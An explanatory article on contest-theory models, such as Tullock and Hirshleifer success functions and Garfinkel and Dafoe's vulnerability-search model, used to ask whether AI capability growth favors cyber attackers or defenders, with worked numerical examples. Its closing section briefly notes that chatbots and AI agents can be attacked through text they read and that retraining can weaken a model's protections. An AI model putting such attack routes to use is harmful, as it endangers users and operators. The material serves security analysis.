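# Contest theory models of whether AI capability growth favors attackers

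## What is a contest model, and what does it mean to favor attackers?

A contest model is a mathematical description of a conflict in which each side's success depends on the effort both sides put in. Effort can mean soldiers, working hours, money or computing power. Economists use such models to study competition and war. The versions relevant here have an attacker, who wants to take, damage or learn something, and a defender, who wants to prevent that. They can be used to study which side gains when artificial intelligence (AI) makes both more capable. For example, the same AI tools can help a criminal find a way into a hospital's computers and help the hospital's staff close it.

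At the center of the model stands the contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from the two efforts. Two researchers then at Oxford University, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, wrote it in its most general form:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's, and S measures how well the attack goes. E[S] is the expected value of S, meaning its average over many repeats of the same contest. Economists usually let S take only two values, success or failure, so that E[S] is the probability of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow any quantity, such as the area of land an army captures. The formula doesn't specify F, and much of the disagreement about AI is over which F to use. In a Tullock contest, for example, success depends on the ratio of the two efforts, and in a Hirshleifer contest on the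 difference between them.

In a simple example, a burglar tries to enter a house with ten windows. The owner has fitted D of them with locks that the burglar can't open or see from outside. The burglar has time to try A windows, chosen at random. If five windows are locked and the burglar has time to try one, the chance of getting in is one half. With time to try two, it is 1 − (5/10 × 4/9), or about 78 percent. The contest success function for this house gives the burglar's chance of getting in for every pair of A and D.

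In computer security, the unlocked windows are vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly in its glossary, including weak procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, though it protects only the users who install it. The attack surface is the set of all places where an attack could succeed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, exploited four zero-days in Microsoft Windows. The coordination center CERT/CC notes in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* that specialists use "zero-day" in several conflicting senses. The sense given here suits a contest because it depends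 on what each side has found.

### Two measures of the balance

The offense-defense balance is, loosely, how easy attacking is compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 to help explain when states feel threatened by one another, and writers on cybersecurity later borrowed it. Garfinkel and Dafoe turn it into two quantities that can be computed from F.

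One is the ratio of efforts at which the attacker reaches a chosen level of success, s:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

The defender's effort is the numerator, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. The other measure instead fixes the ratio at some value r, so that the defender puts in r times as much effort as the attacker, and gives the attacker's resulting success, F(D/r, D). Both measures are functions of D, so both can change as the contest grows. The burglary table shows both measures. Its two middle columns are for a burglar who wants at least an even chance of getting in, and its last column is for one who always has time for half as many tries as there are locks.

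| Windows locked (D) | Fewest tries for at least an even chance | D divided by those tries | Chance of getting in with D/2 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 83% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 10 | no number suffices | – | 0% |

Every row of the last column has two locks for each try, but the burglar's chance of success rises, then falls, and finally disappears. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive scaling when the attacker does better as both sides' efforts grow in a fixed proportion, and defensive scaling when the attacker does worse. They call it offensive-then-defensive scaling when growth helps the attacker at low levels of effort and the defender at high ones, as in the burglary example.

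A change "favors attackers", in this sense, if it leaves them better off than they were before. Going from six locks to eight favors the owner, even though a burglar with four tries still gets in two times out of three. People who argue about cyberattacks often confuse whether attackers have the advantage with whether a change helps them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University sets aside the old dispute over whether attackers already have the advantage in cyberspace and considers only which way AI will shift the balance.

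### What a fixed ratio hides

Military writers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. Some scholars have defined the whole offense-defense balance as a ratio of this kind. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the investment ratio an attacker needs for victory, so if it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio is constant, so that $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and $3 billion just enough to beat $1 billion. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann avoided this assumption by tying the ratio to the forces the defender has actually deployed. Their balance therefore varies with the size of those forces, though they did not draw out this consequence. Both definitions also treat victory as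 all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker reaches the ratio. That may be adequate for conquest, but it fits poorly with a campaign to disrupt a country's power supply, which can partly succeed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a wall. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, the attacker goes around and the wall achieves little. If both sides' budgets double, the ratio between them stays the same and the attacker has twice the army, but the wall now covers the entire border and the attacker can no longer go around it. The second half of the wall is worth far more than the first, and no single ratio can express that. Their historical parallel is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not extend along the border with Belgium, in significant part because of cost, and the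 successful German plan of attack depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This can't be tested, and the example shows that scale can matter but not how often it does.

The 3:1 rule may still hold, since it describes a fight at one place. How often an attacker can bring about such a fight on favorable terms depends on how much of the front the defender has covered.

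### Three ways technology can shift the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can affect a contest. It can create a new form of conflict, as networked computers did by making cyber conflict possible. It can also change the success function of an existing conflict. For armies of the same size, attack was much harder in the First World War than in the mid-nineteenth century because of machine guns and barbed wire. Or it can leave the function unchanged but increase the efforts that go into it, either by making societies richer or by making each unit of spending buy more.

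"AI capability growth" here mainly means the last of these. If a new model lets attackers and defenders search the same software for the same kinds of flaw faster, A and D both rise and F stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe interpret better tools for finding vulnerabilities this way. They also argue that increases in effort under an unchanged function, which earlier writers mostly neglected, will become harder to ignore as conflict becomes more digital, because copying a program costs very little.

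The separation is less clear in practice. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that attackers and defenders might find the same vulnerabilities more often with automated tools than with human searchers, which would change F in the defender's favor. Lohn expects AI to produce more code that needs protection and AI systems that are themselves targets, both of which alter the attack surface. A forecast that treats AI only as added effort leaves these effects out, so they have to be accounted for separately.

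Whether a given advance counts as more effort or as a new function also depends on the unit of effort. Suppose an attacker and a defender each spend $1 million a year on looking for vulnerabilities, and the price of a search falls tenfold. Measured in dollars, neither side is putting in any more than before, so if the outcome changes, F must have changed. Measured in searches, both efforts have grown tenfold and F is the same as ever. The two descriptions are compatible. If a dollar buys the attacker *a* units of capability and the defender *d* units, then

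E[S] = F(*a* × attacker's dollars, *d* × defender's dollars)

and AI progress shows up as a rise in *a* and *d*. Price falls on this scale are realistic: *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the drop in the cost of a given level of AI performance on standard tests at roughly five- to tenfold a year. An analyst who tracks only budgets could therefore report a stable contest during a period of very rapid growth.

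The choice of unit can even reverse the answer when *a* and *d* rise at different rates. If half of the defender's million dollars pays for human work that AI does not make cheaper, the tenfold price fall gives the attacker ten times its old capability and the defender 5.5 times. The contest is still even when effort is measured in dollars, but the attacker has almost twice the defender's effort when it is measured in capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, also says that the balance moves toward whichever side's costs fall faster.

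Both units have problems. Dollars are relatively easy to count, but Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Capability is closer to what decides the contest, but measuring it requires defining a unit. Garfinkel and Dafoe list another option, the utility each side gives up by investing, which is often the most relevant quantity for strategy but is hard to measure. Capability is the natural choice for studying growth in AI capability, but equal budgets need not produce equal growth.

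### Is there one balance at all?

The main objection to this approach is that cyber conflict has no single offense-defense balance to shift. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of technology and security, makes this case in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2016), an article on the Stuxnet operation. She argues that any measurement has to include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost, that costs depend heavily on an organization's skill, and that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical machinery. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a shorter version for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost.

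Whether Stuxnet favored the attackers depends on how success is measured. By Slayton's estimate, it probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian nuclear program by less than three months. Much of the money went on learning how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, which engineers rarely record on a computer. The defender therefore did better on cost. But both governments valued the Iranian program at much more than either spent, so the attack may still have seemed worthwhile to them. The attackers also succeeded if the measure is getting into the network.

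Lohn reaches a similar position by examining how AI might affect cyber conflict. Lohn gathers nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage in cyberspace, nine for a defensive one, and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, then works through how AI might affect each. The survey lists 44 effects, which do not all favor the same side. For instance, AI may speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which could help either side. It may also write patches faster, but organizations have usually taken much longer to install patches than developers took to write them. Lohn concludes that there is "no single answer", partly because "balance" can refer to money, damage, coercion, the likelihood of war or inconvenience. The survey rests on structured brainstorming, and Lohn calls its assessments preliminary. It also doesn't estimate the size of each effect, so it could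 not show which side gains overall.

Some apparent disagreements about AI may come from describing different contests. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that new AI systems may help attackers disproportionately. An essay on the website Lawfare predicts that automation will make the least difference when state-sponsored hackers attack large, wealthy organizations, and says it may even calm conflict between states. Both could be right if a small firm facing a criminal gang is in a different contest from a bank facing an intelligence service.

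A contest model can accommodate all this, and has to, because F is undefined until the modeler specifies who is attacking whom, what the attacker is after and how to score the result. S could be, for example, the number of zero-days that an intelligence agency can expect to find in one operating system in a year, or the days of lost service at a regional hospital. Growth in AI capability could raise one and lower the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this point and prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Slayton's and Lohn's arguments are strong objections to the general claim that AI favors offense in cyberspace, but much weaker objections to a claim about a particular contest.

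Two parts of the objection still hold. First, F relates effort to success but does not include the value of success, so it cannot explain by itself why a state would pay for something like Stuxnet. To explain that, a modeler has to add each side's gains and costs. Second, naming the actors can hide differences among them. In their model of vulnerability discovery, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a system as one collective defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organizations that lag behind in security, points out that the optimistic half of their result assumes that companies will invest in defense. A software maker and its best-run customers may do so while a small clinic using the same program does not, so a model of attacks on the clinic should use the clinic's own D.

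## How do Tullock's and Hirshleifer's models answer the question?

The economist Gordon Tullock developed the most widely studied contest success function to analyze rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbyists spend on winning favors from governments. With A for the attacker's effort and D for the defender's, it gives the attacker's chance of success as

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

where m is a positive number. When m is 1, the chance is simply the attacker's share of the total effort, as in a raffle where each unit of effort buys one ticket. An attacker who puts in 1 unit against a defender's 4 succeeds 20 percent of the time.

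Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula that uses the difference between the two efforts instead:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − A)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k is again positive. The two formulas are easier to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, a 20 percent chance of success means odds of 0.25.

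Tullock: odds = (A/D)^m

Hirshleifer: odds = exp(k(A − D))

The constants m and k set the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in success. In a Tullock contest, an attacker with twice the defender's effort wins about 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 89 percent if m is 3. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". The contest approaches a coin toss as m approaches zero, however much effort each side makes. As m grows without limit, the side that exerts more effort always wins, as the larger side does in the combat equations F. W. Lanchester published in 1916.

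Economists who model cybersecurity often choose the Tullock form. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that expose themselves to attack by deploying AI, uses it with m equal to 1 as its baseline. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where rewards can be partial and success changes smoothly with effort. These are not arguments about capability growth, but the choice of form largely determines what effects of growth a model predicts.

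### What each formula assumes

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived both forms from axioms, properties that one might want any such formula to have. Both derivations assume that more effort improves a side's chances, that two sides that swap efforts also swap chances, and that a contest between two parties doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Together, these axioms lead to the formula f(A) / (f(A) + f(D)), where f is an increasing function.

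One more property determines f. If multiplying every effort by the same number must leave the chances unchanged, f must be a power of effort, which gives the Tullock form. If adding the same amount to every effort must leave the chances unchanged, f must be an exponential, which gives the Hirshleifer form. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance, and derives a family of formulas that mix the two.

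Scale invariance therefore means that proportional growth makes no difference. The Tullock form assumes scale invariance, so a modeler who uses it to conclude that growth in AI capability favors neither side has only restated an assumption.

The usual argument for scale invariance is about units, and it doesn't show that real growth is neutral. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, reasonably call scale invariance desirable when effort is measured in money or military units, because the answer shouldn't depend on whether someone counts battalions or regiments. But switching from dollars to cents multiplies every figure by 100 without changing anything in the world, whereas a hundredfold increase in what both sides actually do is a real change. The Hirshleifer form can also accommodate the switch to cents if the modeler divides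 k by 100, since k measures decisiveness *per dollar*.

The axiomatic proofs of these formulas also don't cover a contest between one attacker and one defender. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, points out that proofs of this kind work only with three or more contestants, and that Blavatskyy found counterexamples for two in 2010. The formulas may still be right for two contestants, but they need some other justification.

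Some support for both forms comes from derivations that Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review in *Contest Functions*. In these, each side's performance combines effort with luck, and the better performance wins. The result is the Tullock form if luck multiplies effort and follows a suitable distribution, and the Hirshleifer form or a close relative if luck adds to effort. In both cases, decisiveness is high when there is little luck.

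The two forms disagree about growth because they treat luck differently. When luck multiplies effort, doubling both efforts doubles the luck, so the stronger side is no safer than before. When luck is added to effort, doubling both efforts doubles the gap between the sides but not the luck, so upsets become rarer. Ewerhart and Sun (2024) suggest in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that additive luck may be just as plausible as multiplicative luck, depending on the application. Many real contests probably fall in between. If effort consists of many independent searches, the variation in how many succeed grows roughly with the square root of their number, so luck grows with effort, but more slowly.

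Jia and colleagues also describe a derivation based on research races. If each side runs a number of equally good trials and the best result wins, each side's chance of winning is its share of the trials, which is the Tullock form with m equal to 1. By the same reasoning, an attacker who makes one search for every four by an equally skilled defender will be the first to find a given flaw 20 percent of the time. This holds whether they make five searches in total or five million. This is a good argument for the Tullock form when the contest is to be first, though being first is only one part of most attacks.

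The two formulas are also more closely related than their names suggest. A Tullock contest in dollars is a Hirshleifer contest in the *logarithm* of dollars, because every tenfold increase in a sum adds the same amount to its logarithm. If an analyst scores AI capability by adding one point for each tenfold increase in computing power, putting those points into the Hirshleifer formula gives a Tullock contest in computing power. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive a scale-invariant formula in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two efforts. To interpret a model based on differences, one therefore has to know which quantity is being compared, such as computing power or its logarithm.

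### Why Hirshleifer preferred differences

One of Hirshleifer's two main objections to ratios was that a side that makes no effort in a Tullock contest loses everything as soon as its opponent makes any. In a real conflict, a country may surrender without fighting and still expect to keep something, because the victor has to put effort into finding and carrying off the spoils. Hirshleifer's form allows for this by leaving a side with zero effort some chance of success, or some share of the prize.

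The other complaint concerns where extra effort matters most. Hirshleifer argued that in battle, going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain. His curve is therefore steepest at equal forces. When m is above 1, a Tullock curve is steepest before that point. For example, with m equal to 3 and a defender with 100 units, an attacker's returns start to diminish at about 79 units, when the chance of winning is only one third. With m at 1 or below, returns diminish from the first unit. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally put the turning point close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed the slight difference to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

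Ewerhart (2021) proves in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that if a formula is smooth and scale-invariant, treats the two sides alike and always rewards effort, it can't be steepest at equal forces. A modeler who accepts Hirshleifer's observation about battle therefore has to give up either smoothness or the idea that proportional growth is always neutral.

Hirshleifer expected the choice between ratios and differences to depend on the conditions of the fight. Ratios should work when the battlefield is uniform, both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose effectiveness. Differences should work when there are places of refuge, when information is imperfect and when the winning side gets tired or distracted. Many cyberattacks look more like the second case, because the intruder doesn't know the network well and the victim may have backups that the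 intruder can't reach.

However, the way Hirshleifer's formula treats zero effort fits a prize that both sides already partly hold better than one the attacker has to take. The formula gives an idle defender a chance of success, which seems right, since a small firm with no security budget may go years without a break-in. But it also gives an idle attacker a chance. With k at 0.5 and the defender investing 2 units, an attacker who does nothing succeeds about 27 percent of the time. In a border dispute, this could mean that a state keeps part of the territory without fighting for it, but it makes no sense for a burglary or a data theft.

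Yu's axioms allow a different repair. They lead to a Tullock form in which each side may have a head start, a fixed amount that counts in its favor whatever it invests. If only the defender has one, of size b, and m is 1, then

p = A / (A + D + b)

A defender who makes no effort now has some chance of winning, while an attacker who makes none still has no chance. The head start could represent protection that requires no extra effort from the defender, such as a phone's secure default settings. Jia and colleagues discuss a formula of the same form and suggest imagining a third party, "Nature", whose effort never changes. The constant in their formula stands for the chance of a draw, which is usually as bad as a defeat for an attacker.

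### What growth does when efforts are given

Suppose that AI multiplies both efforts by g, with everything else as before. In the Tullock form the g's cancel:

(gA)^m / ((gA)^m + (gD)^m) = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

A Tullock contest has neither offensive nor defensive scaling, because the attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. The ratio needed for a given chance of success is therefore the same at every scale. The fixed investment ratios that Garfinkel and Dafoe criticized, such as 3:1 at any budget, share this central assumption. Making one side more effective does not change the result. If each unit of defense counts for three units of attack, the attacker's odds are lower, but they stay the same as both sides' efforts grow in proportion.

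What does change the result is giving the two sides different exponents, so that

odds = A^rA / D^rD

An exponent measures how quickly a side's strength responds to its effort. With an exponent of 0.8, a 1 percent increase in effort adds about 0.8 percent to strength. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) studies contests of this kind and uses "strength" as the name for the returns to effort themselves. Multiplying both efforts by g now multiplies the attacker's odds by

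g^(rA − rD)

Suppose the attacker has exponent 1, the defender has exponent 0.8, and the attacker starts with a 20 percent chance of success. Tenfold growth on both sides multiplies the attacker's odds by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.40 and the chance of success to about 28 percent. If the exponents are swapped, the same growth cuts the chance from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

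The effect is slow. With exponents of 1 and 0.8, capability must grow about a thousandfold to raise the attacker's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. But the effect never stops or reverses, so a small and uncertain difference in exponents would completely decide the long-run outcome. The exponents might differ for ordinary reasons. For example, a defender's extra alarms may need people to investigate them, while an attacker's extra attempts run on their own. From such reasons we can infer at most which exponent is larger. Unequal exponents also violate scale invariance. Yu's theorem allows each side its own weight and head start but requires all sides to share one exponent.

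A head start has a similar effect, for the simpler reason that growth makes it less important. If the defender's head start b is 3 and each side exerts one unit of effort, the attacker's chance is 1/5, or 20 percent. After both efforts grow tenfold, it is 10/23, or about 43 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as growth continues. The defender's effort grows as much as the attacker's, but its head start stays fixed. If the attacker has the head start instead, growth helps the defender.

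In the Hirshleifer form, growth multiplies the gap between the two sides, which raises the odds to the power g:

exp(k(gA − gD)) = (exp(k(A − D)))^g

Multiplying both efforts by the same factor helps whoever is ahead. With k at 0.5, A at 1 and D at 2, the attacker's chance of winning is about 38 percent. Fivefold growth widens the gap from 1 to 5 and cuts that chance to about 8 percent. If the efforts are swapped, the attacker's chance rises from 62 percent to 92 percent. An exactly even contest stays even. The formula itself favors neither attackers nor defenders, so anyone who uses it has to consider who is ahead today, a question Lohn sets aside.

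The results above assume that AI multiplies effort, but it could also add to it. If a free AI model gives a novice and an expert the same absolute amount of extra capability, the odds in Hirshleifer's model stay the same. The odds in Tullock's model, which didn't change when AI multiplied both sides' effort equally, now shift toward the weaker side. For example, an attacker with 1 unit of effort against a defender's 4 has a 20 percent chance of winning in Tullock's model. If each side gains 9 units, the contest becomes 10 against 13, and the attacker's chance rises to about 43 percent. Forecasts of AI "uplift" for attackers and defenders often don't specify whether AI multiplies capability or adds to it.

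### When both sides choose their effort

The discussion so far has taken each side's effort as given. In practice, each side decides how much to invest, and it will invest more if success is worth more or effort costs less. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, includes a prize and a cost function in its definition of a contest, along with the success function. Adding the prize and cost function also meets part of Slayton's objection.

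Let VA be what success is worth to the attacker and VD what preventing it is worth to the defender. Let cA and cD be the costs of a unit of effort. With m equal to 1, the attacker's expected gain is

VA × A/(A + D) − cA × A

A little more effort raises the expected winnings at the rate VA × D/(A + D)^2 and the costs at the rate cA. The attacker does best where the two are equal. The defender's calculation has the same structure, so that

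VA × D/(A + D)^2 = cA

VD × A/(A + D)^2 = cD

When both conditions hold, the contest is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Dividing one equation by the other gives A/D = (VA/cA) / (VD/cD), and the attacker's chance of success is

pA = (VA/cA) / (VA/cA + VD/cD)

If AI cuts the attacker's and defender's costs by the same factor, that factor cancels and the odds don't change, but both sides invest more effort. In an even contest, each side invests V/(4c), where V is the value of the prize and c is the cost per unit of effort. A tenfold fall in costs therefore raises each side's effort tenfold, while each still spends a quarter of the prize's value.

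Unequal cost cuts do change the odds. Suppose two sides start with equal values and costs, and AI then makes attack ten times cheaper but defense only four times cheaper. With the decisiveness parameter m at 1, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 10/(10 + 4), or about 71 percent. The defender's chance falls to about 29 percent, even though its tools have improved greatly. The shift is smaller when the contest is less decisive. With m at 0.5, the same cost cuts would raise the attacker's chance to only about 61 percent.

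The stakes matter as much as the costs. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up victims' files and demand payment, might earn the gang $1 million and cost a hospital $10 million. At equal unit costs, the hospital would invest ten times as much as the gang, and the gang would succeed about 9 percent of the time. If the gang's unit costs fell tenfold and the hospital's fourfold, the gang would succeed 20 percent of the time, so the change favors the gang even though the hospital still usually wins.

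The formula assumes that the hospital can and does invest in line with its own losses. It also treats a unit of defense as equally effective whatever the attacker does, whereas in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) the attacker's AI makes existing defenses less effective.

The Hirshleifer form behaves very differently from the Tullock form when each side chooses its effort. In a Tullock contest both sides always invest something, because if neither did, the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty. In a Hirshleifer contest the first unit of effort brings only a limited gain, so doing nothing can be the best choice. Two equal sides both invest nothing as long as V/c, the value of the prize divided by the unit cost of effort, is no more than 4/k. With k at 0.04 and a unit cost of 1, that holds for any prize worth up to 100. If the prize is worth 80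 and AI halves both sides' unit costs, V/c rises to 160 and both start to invest. Their chances of winning remain even, but both are worse off because of the effort they now spend.

Hirshleifer also gives an example in which one side submits. Suppose k is again 0.04, unit costs are 1, and the prize is worth 400 to the defender and 100 to the attacker. The defender invests about 66 units, and the attacker invests nothing because catching up would cost more than it is worth. If both unit costs are halved, a defender who still expected no attack would increase its effort to about 85 units. But the attacker could then buy 129 units for about 65, win 85 percent of the time and make an expected profit of about 21, compared with 3 from investing nothing. Submission is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The equal cost cut brings in an attacker who used to stay out, whereas it would not have changed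 the odds in a Tullock contest.

Past that point, one possible outcome is what Ewerhart calls insurgency, where the stronger side keeps up a steady effort while the weaker one alternates unpredictably between doing nothing and investing heavily. In another, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably. Ewerhart concludes that advances in weapons, including cheaper ones, tend to encourage conflict in this model and only occasionally help to end it. The price of weapons isn't the only factor, though, and *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) shows that investing nothing can remain a good choice even when luck plays very little part.

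This may be the more important difference between the two forms for AI and cybercrime. Much of the worry is about people who currently find attacking too difficult or expensive. In the basic Tullock model, everyone with something to gain is already attacking, at least a little. The Hirshleifer model does include people who don't attack, but it needs the awkward assumption that they receive part of the prize even without attacking.

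### One starting point, five forecasts

The table gives an attacker a 20 percent chance of success and then multiplies both sides' efforts by ten.

| Form of the contest | Attacker's chance after tenfold growth |
|---|---|
| Tullock, equal exponents | 20% |
| Tullock, exponents of 1 for the attacker and 0.8 for the defender | 28% |
| Tullock, exponents of 0.8 for the attacker and 1 for the defender | 14% |
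| Tullock with m = 1, equal efforts and a defender's head start of 3 | 43% |
| Hirshleifer | about 1 in a million |

Filling in this table requires no knowledge of AI. The rows assume the same present conditions and the same amount of growth, and differ only in the formula. A single observation of today's success rate couldn't distinguish between the formulas. That would take observations of the same kind of contest at several scales, and Jia and colleagues discuss how hard it is to estimate such functions from real conflicts. The choice of formula settles much of the answer before any data are collected, so a paper that reports only the answer leaves out the assumption readers most need to check.

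The Hirshleifer forecast looks far too extreme when AI prices can fall tenfold in a year. It would mean that within about a year any clear favorite becomes unstoppable and any clear underdog harmless. The formula may suit battles between armies of roughly similar size but not efforts that change by orders of magnitude. The plain Tullock form is a better default for races to be first, but it assumes no fixed advantages or differences in returns, and few real organizations fit that description. The middle rows are probably the most realistic, but their forecasts differ in direction.

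They also share a limitation with the other two. In every row, growth either has no effect on the attacker's chance of success or keeps moving it in the same direction, however large the growth. In the house with ten windows, the burglar's chance first rose and then fell to zero, because there were only ten windows to lock. Tullock's and Hirshleifer's formulas can't produce this reversal because neither has a term for the number of windows.

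## Why might growth help attackers first and defenders later?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does have such a term. An attacker searches a defender's software for vulnerabilities over some period, and success is the number of zero-days the attacker holds at the end. N, the number of vulnerabilities in the software, corresponds to the number of windows in the house. A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in capability, so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. The model treats all defenders as one side.

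The model makes three simplifying assumptions: which vulnerabilities one side finds doesn't depend on which the other finds, nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the period, and the number each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left to find.

By the last assumption, the attacker finds A vulnerabilities, or all N of them if A is larger than N. The usual notation for the smaller of the two numbers is min(N, A). The defender likewise finds min(N, D). Since N stays fixed, the defender has missed a share of (N − min(N, D))/N. Because the two searches are unrelated, this share is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular vulnerability the attacker has found. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that chance gives the expected number of zero-days:

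E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten vulnerabilities and equal efforts, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At 2 units each, the two sides mostly find different flaws. One more flaw found by the attacker adds 0.8 zero-days, while one more found by the defender removes only 0.2. At 8 units each, these figures swap, because the defender already knows about most of the flaws the attacker could find.

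The effort an attacker needs for a fixed result follows the same pattern. To find one zero-day on average, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who uses 5, so the defender uses 2.5 times as much. The attacker needs 5 units against a defender who uses 8, and the maximum of 10 against one who uses 9. If the defender uses more than 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough to reach that average.

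The pattern also holds when efforts are unequal. If the attacker's effort is at most twice the defender's, the attacker does best when the defender has found half the flaws. An attacker with four times the defender's effort peaks earlier, when it has found all ten flaws and the defender has found 2.5 on average, which leaves the attacker with 7.5 zero-days. After that, only the defender has flaws left to find. Growth therefore eventually helps even a defender with far less effort than the attacker, whereas in a Hirshleifer contest the same defender would fall further and further behind.

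### Diminishing returns

Real searches rarely find flaws at a steady rate until none are left. A more realistic search might make many small tries, each equally likely to hit any of the flaws, including those the searcher already knows. Each side then finds a given flaw with probability 1 − exp(−effort/N). This is a worked variation on the model, though Garfinkel and Dafoe also report that diminishing returns do not disrupt the basic mechanism.

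Let q be the chance that a side misses a given flaw, which is exp(−effort/N). With equal efforts,

E[S] = N × (1 − q) × q

The product (1 − q) × q is largest when q is one half, so the number of zero-days still peaks at N/4, but at an effort of N ln 2, or about 0.69N, instead of 0.5N. With ten flaws, that is 6.9 units of effort on each side.

The decline is much slower, though. At 10 units each, where the original formula gives zero, the attacker still expects 2.3 zero-days. At 20 units it expects 1.2, and at 50 units about 0.07. The number approaches zero but never reaches it. Reducing it to a tenth of a zero-day takes more than six times the effort at the peak, so a defender who has passed the turning point may still be far from that level.

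### Four conditions that produce the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling in any contest over an attack surface:

- Fully defending a place defeats any attack there.
- With enough effort, the defender can fully defend every place, which is saturation.
- At some lower level of effort, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defense.
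- Overall success is built from local successes, so it is close to zero if they all are and substantial if at least one is.

Under the first, second and fourth conditions, the attacker's success falls to about zero when efforts are high. The third and fourth ensure that it is substantial at some lower level of effort. An attacker who makes no effort has no success, so success must rise and then fall as efforts grow. A contest that breaks one of the conditions may or may not follow this pattern.

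Software meets the first condition if the defender can remove a flaw after finding it. Sometimes the defender can only monitor the flaw. For example, a hospital may know that an old scanner has flaws that have no patch, and its staff can closely monitor only a few of them. If they can monitor three flaws out of ten, an attacker who finds all ten can use the other seven, however good the hospital's own search becomes. In that case, growth helps the attacker at every level of effort.

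Repairs can also fail to last. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mentions that bug fixes sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities. Similarly, further training can weaken an AI model's earlier protections.

Saturation is plausible for an ordinary program that nobody changes. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a defender will eventually cover any finite attack surface if every remaining attack keeps at least some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo those repairs.

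How long saturation takes depends heavily on how many attacks each repair stops. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. If a repair stops only the attack that prompted it, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten and each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 520 rounds. The number of separate repairs needed therefore matters more for saturation than the number of attacks.

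Saturation looks much less likely for chatbots and AI agents, because people can attack these systems through the text they read, and new attacks become possible as the systems accept longer inputs. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the supply of attacks is endless, a defender can eventually stop each attack and still always face another that works.

The gaps described in the third condition arise naturally when two sides search separately. To avoid them, the defender would have to find everything the attacker finds, even at low effort.

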